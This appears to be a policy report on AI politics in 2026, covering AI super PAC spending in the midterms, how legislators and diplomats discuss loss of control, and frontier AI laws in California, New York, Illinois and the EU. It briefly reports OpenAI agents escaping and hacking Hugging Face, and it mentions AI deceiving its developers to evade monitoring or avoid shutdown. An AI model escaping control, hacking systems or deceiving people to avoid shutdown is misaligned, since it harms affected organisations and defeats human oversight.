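"Industry" and "safety" are loose labels here because a frontier developer, Anthropic, pays for much of the safety side. It gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its donations on elections, but Amodei also gave $1 million without that restriction. Opponents on the left have noticed the safety side's ties to the industry. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* describes a rival of Scott Wiener, the California legislator behind several AI safety bills, suggesting that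 Wiener would become beholden to Big Tech.

The table gives the main contests, mostly from Gage's account. D and R stand for Democrat and Republican.

| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future against Alex Bores, over $8.1 million; Public First for Bores, about $15 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham (R), $3.2–4.8 million | Graham lost |
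| Ohio, Senate | Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance against Jon Husted (R) | Husted lost |
| Kansas, Senate | Tomorrow Together against Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| Montana 1st and North Carolina 1st Districts | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout (both R); Guardrails Alliance against both | Both lost |
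| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| California 11th District | Public First for Scott Wiener (D), including $3 million to an allied committee | Wiener won |
| Colorado 8th, Ohio 7th and Pennsylvania 7th Districts | Public First for Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter and Bob Brooks (all D) | All three won |
| Texas 9th, Texas 35th and Alabama 2nd Districts | Public First for Alex Mealer, Carlos De La Cruz and Rhett Marques (all R) | All three lost |

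The New York primary in June cost more than any of the others. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. Sledge counts $21.3 million spent for or against Bores, 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The race provides little evidence that campaign spending works, because the industry side defeated Bores but got another supporter of regulation, and the safety side lost despite spending nearly twice as much.

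Leading the Future then became cautious. By 29 October, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group received no new donations in the third quarter and that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI's staff objected. The group even spent $200,000 on a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. It ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent and says it will return in 2028.

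A committee's win rate is a poor measure of its influence, because the committee can raise the rate by funding candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's committee and the model for the AI committees. Fairshake advertised 86 wins in 93 races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's November wins also came in safe seats, except for Moskowitz's.

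The populists' record of 11 wins out of 11 may also overstate their influence. Both committees targeted Husted, so they beat ten people, not 11. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

### How many votes AI decided

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written for Transformer the morning after the election, Hashim (2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The evidence mostly supports this, but NBC's exit poll appears to contradict it, with 56% of voters calling AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

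Far fewer voters name AI unprompted. Hashim and colleagues cite a New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote. Even if AI had made all of them switch from Republican to Democrat, the margin between the parties would have moved by less than one percentage point, and many of them must have been voting Democratic already. AI may also have swayed some people who ranked it second or third. But voters can call several issues a major factor when a pollster lists them, so the 56% is a much looser measure of AI's effect on votes.

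The results by party also suggest that candidates' positions on AI did not decide these races. Of the general-election candidates in the table that Public First supported, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. If AI had been decisive, the Republicans should have done about as well as the Democrats. In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat with industry money beat the Republican with safety money. These are few races, and Public First may have chosen Republicans in harder seats, but party explains the pattern much better than AI does. Hashim's claim that the safety committees "won big" is true only of their Democrats.

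The one result that the wave can't explain is the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles, after Guardrails Alliance campaigned against him. A single incumbent can lose for many reasons, so his defeat is weak evidence against the other results.

Campaign professionals nevertheless acted as if AI influenced votes. The party committee for House Democrats mentioned AI or data centres in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found Democrats running advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races. The messages mostly concerned tax breaks and electricity bills, although one advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning about human extinction. Hashim and colleagues think AI was effective as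 a campaign issue mainly because it added to older complaints about corruption, jobs and the cost of living, which seems right. Abigail Spanberger had already won the Virginia governorship in 2025 partly by promising that data centres would "pay their fair share" for electricity (GZERO Media, *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*).

Politicians' beliefs about the election may matter more for political will than what happened in it. A senator who thinks Husted lost because Sherrod Brown called him "the face of data centers" will behave differently in 2027, even if Husted would have lost anyway. The main effect of Leading the Future's defeats may be that legislators stop fearing it.

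### Whether the anger can become safety policy

Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that politics consists of "stitching together intense voters", even if they are few. Hashim and colleagues compare AI to gun safety and abortion, which have never been among the top five issues for most voters but have swung elections through single-issue voters. On this view, safety advocates need a small committed group and a large number of people who won't object, even if the public doesn't rank takeover risk highly. The polls suggest that a large number of people wouldn't object.

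The backlash also brings in politicians with stronger views than their voters. Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat in Michigan after calling in October for a ban on superintelligent AI and recursive self-improvement. Irwin and colleagues think such bans, and laws making developers liable for harm, could now get serious consideration in Congress. There may not be much time to legislate, though. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht advised people who want AI policy to prepare for the months right after the midterms and pass something before the next primaries begin.

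A third argument is that frontier developers need data centres, so a town that blocks one may slow AI a little even if its only concern is its water supply, although developers can build in other states or abroad. The usual objection is that China would catch up, but Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If he is right, moratoria give the world some more time; otherwise they shrink the American lead that Plans B and C would use for safety work. Either way, the benefit depends on someone using the time well, and a company short of computing power might cut safety research first.

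The main objection is that people are angry about other harms, so politicians can satisfy them without addressing takeover risk. Kokotajlo's list of useful early policies in the same interview includes protection for whistleblowers, better tracking of chips and more AI expertise inside government. None of these was on a ballot in November, and none would lower electricity bills. Moderate Democrats already prefer agreements in which a data centre's owner pays the local community, which would remove the grievance without stopping the data centre. One party insider told Irwin and colleagues that there was no plan, "just various tribes warring in the dark". A year spent on chatbots for children and utility prices could also leave legislators too little time for a safety bill, or it could teach them enough about the industry to write a better one. It's hard to say which is more likely.

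AI safety also risks becoming a Democratic cause. Public First tried to prevent this by funding Republicans, but most of them lost. That leaves fewer Republicans in Congress who owe the safety movement anything, and it may discourage donors from trying again. Republicans still seem quite willing to oppose the industry, though they have shown less interest in the safety movement's reasons for doing so. Abbott stopped the permits in Texas, Florida's Republican attorney general featured his lawsuit against OpenAI in his campaign advertisements, and a Trump-backed committee attacked Democrats for their links to data centres.

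Some on the centre-left think that even Democrats will come to regret their hostility to the technology industry. In a report discussed in Saunders's *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argues that this hostility lost the party working-class voters and young men. In one poll from November 2025, the seven largest technology companies had an average net favourability of +34, while "Big Tech" as a category scored −2. People may dislike the industry in general but like the firms they use. Democrats ran on that hostility in 2026 and won by a wide margin, which is some evidence against the argument, although in a wave year they might have won with almost any message.

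So far the record favours the sceptics. Every binding restriction that the backlash won at the ballot box in November concerned buildings. On loss of control, it has produced a statement, an undecided lawsuit and some new legislators who have yet to fulfil their promises. The same events would be unsurprising on the way to Plan D, with politicians lowering electricity bills while the companies raced on. They are somewhat more likely on the way to the regulatory form of Plan C, because a Congress that no longer fears the industry's money can pass rules that delay a model. The backlash so far offers almost no support for Plan A, since none of these campaigns asked voters to accept an agreement with China. One sign that the anger had turned towards safety would be a data centre moratorium that ended only when the developer had passed an independent safety test.

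## What legislators and diplomats say about losing control of AI

Voters can reward politicians for slowing AI development, but legislators, ministers and diplomats would have to write the laws and sign the agreements, so their statements about AI matter more than the public's. Speaking still commits them to little, though a politician who warns of machines escaping human control risks looking foolish in a way that a poll respondent doesn't. By mid-2026, about 7% of the US Congress had publicly discussed losing control of AI and a similar share of British MPs had signed a statement on superintelligence, but very few had gone further.

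### Segerie's levels of engagement

The best-known attempt to measure this is Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a think tank that briefs European and international officials on AI risk, and sorts policymakers into four levels:

- Level 0: they know that serious people see a big problem.
- Level 1: they are convinced that AI threatens humanity's existence.
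- Level 2: they actively push for measures against that threat.
- Level 3: they keep pushing when it costs them something or leaves them isolated.

Segerie says the median meeting with a senior policymaker starts below Level 0, and guesses that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums are below it too. These are one person's impressions. A commenter proposed eight levels instead, partly to separate people who agree on the record from those who agree only in private, whom any count of public statements misses. Segerie accepted the change.

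Segerie counts only about three members of Congress at Level 3, though he says he may have forgotten others. They are Josh Hawley, a Republican, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Bernie Sanders. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers test frontier models for loss of control, and Hawley did so while his own party's administration was pushing in the opposite direction. In September, Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Hawley's case is probably stronger evidence of political will, because Sanders has attacked large companies for decades and gives up little by attacking AI companies too.

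### The count in Congress

The figure of 7% comes from a tracker kept by the AI Policy Network, which lobbies Congress to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. By summer 2026, 40 current members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. A slightly earlier count included 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats. Segerie places their remarks at Level 0 or 1, but doesn't explain how the tracker decides which remarks count. A member who only wants America to build AGI before China would seem to qualify, even without mentioning loss of control.

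Segerie also reports that the number has grown from a handful in early 2023 and doubles roughly every five and a half months. That rate can't hold for the whole period, because seven doublings would turn five members into 640, and Congress has 535. Going from five to 40 takes three doublings, or one every 13 or 14 months, so the faster rate can only describe a more recent stretch. If it continued, every member would have spoken by spring 2028, against late 2030 at the slower rate. Neither date is a serious forecast, because the members who are easiest to persuade speak first and elections replace some of them. But the gap matters in Kokotajlo's scenario, where a president chooses a course in 2028 or 2029, because most of Congress would have discussed the problem by then only at the faster rate.

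*What Washington Says About AGI*, a separate count from January 2026, found roughly 20 members who took AGI seriously. Its author used one language model to search for each member's public statements and another to score them, and warns that the results are noisy. An increase from 20 in January to 40 in summer would fit the faster rate, but the two counts used such different methods that the fit may be a coincidence.

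That count found no partisan split in awareness of AGI. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, based on a journalist's database of statements and bills, found that views on AI now largely follow party lines, with Democrats wanting more guardrails and most Republicans preferring a hands-off approach. Members of both parties can expect AGI and still disagree about whether to regulate it, and their views on regulation matter more for political will than their awareness of AGI.

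### Which danger members have in mind

At a House hearing in June 2025, members used the idea of losing control of AI in different ways. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight a rogue AI army, then warned that China is making an all-out push to dominate AGI and must not succeed (U.S. Congress, 2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Jill Tokuda asked whether any country, "including our own", could lose control and create an independent AI actor. The Republican Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members.

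Tokuda and Johnson were addressing Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, so the organisation that counts members' statements also prompts some of them. This isn't improper, but it means the count partly reflects how hard lobbyists have worked.

Some members of Congress who expect AGI draw only Krishnamoorthi's conclusion. *What Washington Says About AGI* lists the Republicans Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie as taking AGI seriously but worrying only about losing a race to China. They would likely support Plan B's measures against Chinese AI, or a race at full speed. A rising count of members who take AGI seriously is therefore weak evidence of support for a slowdown unless it separates fear of AI from fear of China's AI.

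At a House roundtable in April 2026, the Republican Eli Crane spoke of "engineering our own destruction". According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, other members raised different worries, including federal workers feeding sensitive data to chatbots and AI-made pornography of real people. John McGuire feared that a model might stop American forces from using lethal force because it judged this immoral. This is also a fear of losing control of AI, but the obvious remedy would be to make military AI more obedient.

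The summer count is probably out of date. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly. Rozen reported for Reuters that lawmakers reacted more broadly than they had to earlier warnings from company staff, and that some who spoke up don't often engage forcefully with AI policy. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes proposals from both parties after high-profile cyber incidents raised concern that developers were losing control of their models. Some of this interest may last, but lawmakers also risked unusually little by speaking up, because the election was two months away and voters disliked AI companies.

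### Parliaments in Britain and Canada

Outside the United States, the campaign group ControlAI asks legislators to sign statements, and signatures are easier to count than remarks. The fullest account of its British campaign is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author. They belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

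With about three advisers working on Parliament, ControlAI gathered 125 signatures in the 16 months to 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 came from Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 7% of MPs have signed. About half of the politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support it later signed. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, also asks individual parliamentarians to back a specific position, but it relies on pressure from their constituents. It took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians.

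The British text is fairly mild. It mentions extinction only to note that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk a global priority. But signatories agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to deliver the binding regulation it promised. Such regulation would fit the regulatory form of Plan C. In March, only 11 MPs co-sponsored a more demanding proposal, an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency.

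Most of the signatories also have little say over government policy. Between late 2024 and late 2025, British ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. lgonza and a co-author point out that ControlAI was mainly seeking out backbenchers, so the comparison isn't like for like. It still shows that ministers hear most from the industry and its allies.

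A few supporters of a ban on superintelligence once held high office. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, argues in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that no state has an interest in a technology nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence (Browne, 2026). He is the only former minister cited here who makes the case at length. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence, but such private members' bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

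More than 30 Canadian MPs and senators backed a stronger statement at its launch, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada says the country should negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, a position that belongs with Plans A and S. One signatory, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's roughly 20 MPs. If the total includes all of them, they make up most of this cross-party group. Canada would also give up little under a ban, since the leading developers are elsewhere.

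Canadian parliamentarians have heard extended testimony about losing control of AI. On 1 December, a witness asked the House of Commons ethics committee to recognise the risk of extinction and support a treaty banning superintelligence (Canadian House of Commons, 2025). In February, the same committee heard Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist David Krueger (openparliament.ca). In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea (2026) says the group's work led to these hearings. Hearings mainly show what the witnesses believe, but members chose to spend scarce committee time on the subject. The Commons industry committee, which finished its own AI hearings in June, dealt with defence, autonomous weapons and public trust (Giuliani, 2026).

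The campaign has barely begun in Germany. ControlAI's German statement shows one supporter and still says that "Canada should negotiate" the agreement.

### The submissions to the United Nations

Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in 2026, the organisers invited written submissions and received 1,534. Segerie's team searched them for exact strings of letters. A reader objected and had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, judge each submission by its meaning instead. The table gives both results and Segerie's response.

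| What was looked for | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | 518 | 34% |
| Biological risk | 32 | 2% |
| "superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "artificial general intelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "takeover" | 1 | 0.1% |
| Loss of control or similar, judged by Claude | 108 | 7% |
| Explicitly existential risk, judged by Segerie with another Claude model | about 9 | 0.6% |

String matching exaggerated the contrast, because "cyber" is part of many common words, whereas a search for "takeover" misses anyone who writes "take over" or "disempowerment". The African Union, for example, warned that an AI might deceive people into thinking it safe to avoid being shut down. String matching can also overstate concern. Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, wanted "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat", which a search for "existential threat" would count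 as concern.

Segerie conceded that searching for "takeover" was too narrow and added the 7% figure to the post, but maintained that loss of control differs from existential risk. That distinction is fair. IHRB's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from a human rights institute, lists "loss of control in high-stakes contexts" beside accidents and malicious use, and the phrase could describe a faulty hospital system. The figure of nine is a minimum, because Segerie reread only the 64 submissions that his tool had tagged as discussing AI with its own goals. Even if the true number were three times as high, the share would be below 2%.

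Few of these texts came from diplomats. Civil society groups sent the largest share, and more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The submissions are better evidence of what diplomats are told than of what they think. Segerie attributes much of the silence to self-censorship, and describes a joint submission by about ten organisations that named no specific risk, although most of them had signed a call for red lines on AI. But many groups probably wrote about other harms because they care more about them. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* meets again in New York in May 2027. A new round of submissions would allow a fairer count, with rules fixed in advance.

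### Diplomats who have heard the argument

Governments say little about loss of control in their joint declarations. Segerie reports that child safety was the main AI risk discussed at the latest G7 meeting, and that the ministers' declaration named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not loss of control. Every government must agree to such a text, so one reluctant government could have kept it out. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that at the February 2026 summit in Delhi, company executives talked about AGI arriving soon while the official agenda continued to move away from frontier AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) also describes a shift from safety towards adoption and development.

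Segerie's explanation is that most officials have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who attended the Delhi summit, thinks many know the argument and refuse to accept it. *The Moving and the Still* (Ball, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that their countries' plans may be worthless if superintelligence is near, so it is more comfortable to discuss small models and local uses, where those countries can compete. The second is that they regard AGI as an imperialist idea that American technologists are trying to impose on them. Delegates repeatedly told each other that frontier progress was levelling off, a belief that later events have undermined.

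The two may be describing different people. The British sign-up rate suggests that ignorance explains a lot among backbenchers, although those who accept a meeting are presumably more open to persuasion. Delhi was full of AI policy specialists, who are the most likely to have heard the argument already. Segerie replies that Ball reports changing some minds there, and that distrust of American messengers is a reason to send people from other countries. But Segerie's own experience partly supports Ball. After the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed governments, ministerial advisers became more interested in cyberattacks but mostly not in other AI risks, and some asked whether it was just hype.

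Segerie is arguing for more advocacy funding, which gives him a reason to estimate awareness low, while ControlAI needs to show donors that its briefings work, which gives it a reason to estimate high. Both may also miss concern that officials keep private. Ball says that people who expect powerful AI now discuss it mostly in private, because raising it in public is slightly discrediting. Officials like that could speak up quickly once the subject became respectable, and some of the American lawmakers who spoke up in September may already have been concerned in private. Until then, officials who avoid the subject at summits because it is awkward are unlikely to start a quarrel with Washington or a large employer over it.

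## Frontier AI laws in force: California, New York and the European Union

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws regulating the companies that train frontier models. Binding rules are stronger evidence of political will than speeches, but only the European law clearly lets a regulator take a model off the market. In California and New York, governors vetoed or negotiated away the provisions that came closest to granting that power.

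### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first of the American laws. The state senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8 in September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The bill's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The law lists three ways a model could cause such an incident: helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without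 meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts most of these provisions (final text, New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, also closely follows California's definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

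The EU's AI Act uses a different category, general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies that put such models on the market can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Most of the relevant companies have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

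| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Close to California's | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Close to California's | None |
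| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Publish a framework; pay for a yearly independent audit | Notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model and reduce its risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
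| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Power to delay or stop a model | No | No | Apparently not | Yes, on the EU market |

The revenue test leaves a gap that matters for takeover risk. A well-funded company that trains frontier models but sells almost nothing, perhaps because it plans to go straight to superintelligence, would not count as a large developer. Neither California nor New York would require it to provide a safety framework or explain how it uses its models internally. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the penalties in both states apply only to large developers.

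New York bars a large developer from developing or deploying a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mostly lists owners, addresses and contact people, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A more useful provision creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules and that developers will fund.

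Illinois became the first state to require yearly audits by an independent third party when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the bill passed the House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously. The vote makes repeal unlikely, but it also suggests that few legislators expected the bill to burden anyone much.

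California added two laws in 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Both laws prepare for mandatory checks on frontier models but do not yet require them.

### What politicians took out

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required developers to consider any "unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm" and describe in detail when they would shut a model down completely. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened in the state debate, which was unusual, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

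SB 53, which Senator Scott Wiener also wrote, has no shutdown requirement and greatly reduces the companies' potential liability, according to Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers*. Wiener based it on the advice of experts whom Newsom convened after the veto. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes the experts' approach as "trust, but verify".

Lobbying by the technology industry weakened even this narrower bill before it passed, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed its protection for whistleblowers. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming has to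 rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

New York's legislature initially passed a bolder bill. The June 2025 version banned developers from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul sought to scale the bill back after industry lobbying. She agreed in December to sign the original if legislators made her changes the following year (Ha, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, 2025). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

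| RAISE Act | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Developers may not deploy a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Court orders | The attorney general can ask a court to order compliance | The attorney general can seek only fines |
| Safety measures | Developers must have "appropriate safeguards" | Developers must follow their own framework |
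| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such duty |
| Incidents to report | Include a model acting without a user's request, escaped model weights and failed controls, if they show an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic damage, plus some cases in which a model deceives its developer |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
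| Internal use | No regular reports | Risk summaries every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| Regulator | Existing state bodies | A new office that can write rules |
| Start | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

The amendment also strengthened the law in some ways, by adding reports on internal use and a new regulator. A permanent office with experts might achieve more than a vague ban that no court had interpreted. But the amendment removed the state's power to keep a dangerous model from the public.

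The change in the definition of an incident mattered within months, when OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Without the amendment, New York's law would have been in force since March, and the hack would probably have counted as a model acting without a user's request, which OpenAI would have had to report within 72 hours. Instead, no American frontier law required a report. California said the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 mostly counts an incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. It makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but not in tests designed to elicit that behaviour. SB 53 was written partly with loss of control in mind, but it did not cover the best-known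 case so far. Wiener now says Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

European politicians, by contrast, strengthened the AI Act while they were writing it. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to limit such duties to codes of conduct, but the final law made them binding. But Europe has only smaller developers, such as France's Mistral, and no leading frontier developer to lose, so its governments risk less by adopting strict rules than California's government would.

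### Enforcement so far

The number of incidents companies have reported to California is not public. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The first anonymised summary is due from January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether companies have had few serious incidents or the legal definition excludes most of them.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been the most active enforcer. In February 2026 he was building an AI accountability programme and investigating Elon Musk's company xAI over sexual images that its chatbot had made of real people (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The xAI investigation has little to do with takeover risk, but in September his office opened an investigation into OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, then subpoenaed the company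 for details of its model security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). This is the strongest evidence of political will in any American state so far, because a public authority is acting against a leading developer over a failure to control its AI. The suit doesn't yet show that the state can impose a serious cost. Under SB 53 alone, the fine for each violation would be at most $1 million, less than a day's revenue for any company large enough to face it.

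In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It may have changed its mind about the danger. It may also have seen that stricter rules were coming and preferred rules that bound its rivals too.

The European Commission gained its powers to enforce the AI Act on 2 August, days after the first reports of an autonomous AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). Its AI Office can now demand information from a company and access to its models, require it to reduce risks, fine it, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine.

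The Commission describes these powers as a last resort. It prefers technical talks with the companies and says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". Talks may well produce better safety work than fines would, but they give outsiders little to judge. The AI Office may also be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Tech Jacks Solutions reports an Epoch AI count of more than 30 models past the 10²⁵ threshold by May 2026.

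No authority appears to have fined a frontier developer under any of the four laws.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU also amended the AI Act in July 2026, through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The main delay applies to "high-risk" systems, which are products and services in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, rather than to frontier AI. The deadlines for high-risk systems move to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

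The Omnibus did not change the August 2026 start of frontier enforcement, and it gave the AI Office more to do. When one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the office now has exclusive responsibility for supervising the system (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). A chatbot that a frontier developer builds on its own model is an example.

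The Omnibus is therefore weak evidence that European political will for frontier safety has fallen. It does show that the EU will postpone a rule it has already passed when companies and standards bodies aren't ready. The Commission would face the same pressure to delay if recalling a frontier model threatened to disrupt thousands of European businesses.

### First steps or existing practice

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the Illinois audits as part of a broader shift from asking companies to disclose their practices to checking those practices. On this reading, SB 53 was a first step. It gave regulators staff, definitions and a flow of information, and each later law could require a little more. New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, Illinois added audits, and the EU gained the power to recall models.

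The best evidence for this reading came on 18 November, when Newsom endorsed expert recommendations that go well beyond the bill he vetoed two years earlier. That bill would have asked developers to plan for a shutdown, among other things. The new recommendations would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, set baseline standards itself, and require independent testing from training onwards. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

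But these are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. He can take credit for them without getting them through the legislature or defending them when a company threatens to leave the state. His successor will decide whether California takes that risk. The federal government might also override any law that results, and SB 53, by its own terms, gives way to federal law.

On a sceptical reading, these laws mostly write down what companies already do. The California and New York laws themselves state that the major developers have "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of safety frameworks. Companies can satisfy the transparency requirement with the system cards they were already issuing, and the Illinois audits check whether a company complies with its own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026)). Auditors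 can report a company for breaking those standards but can't require it to adopt stricter ones.

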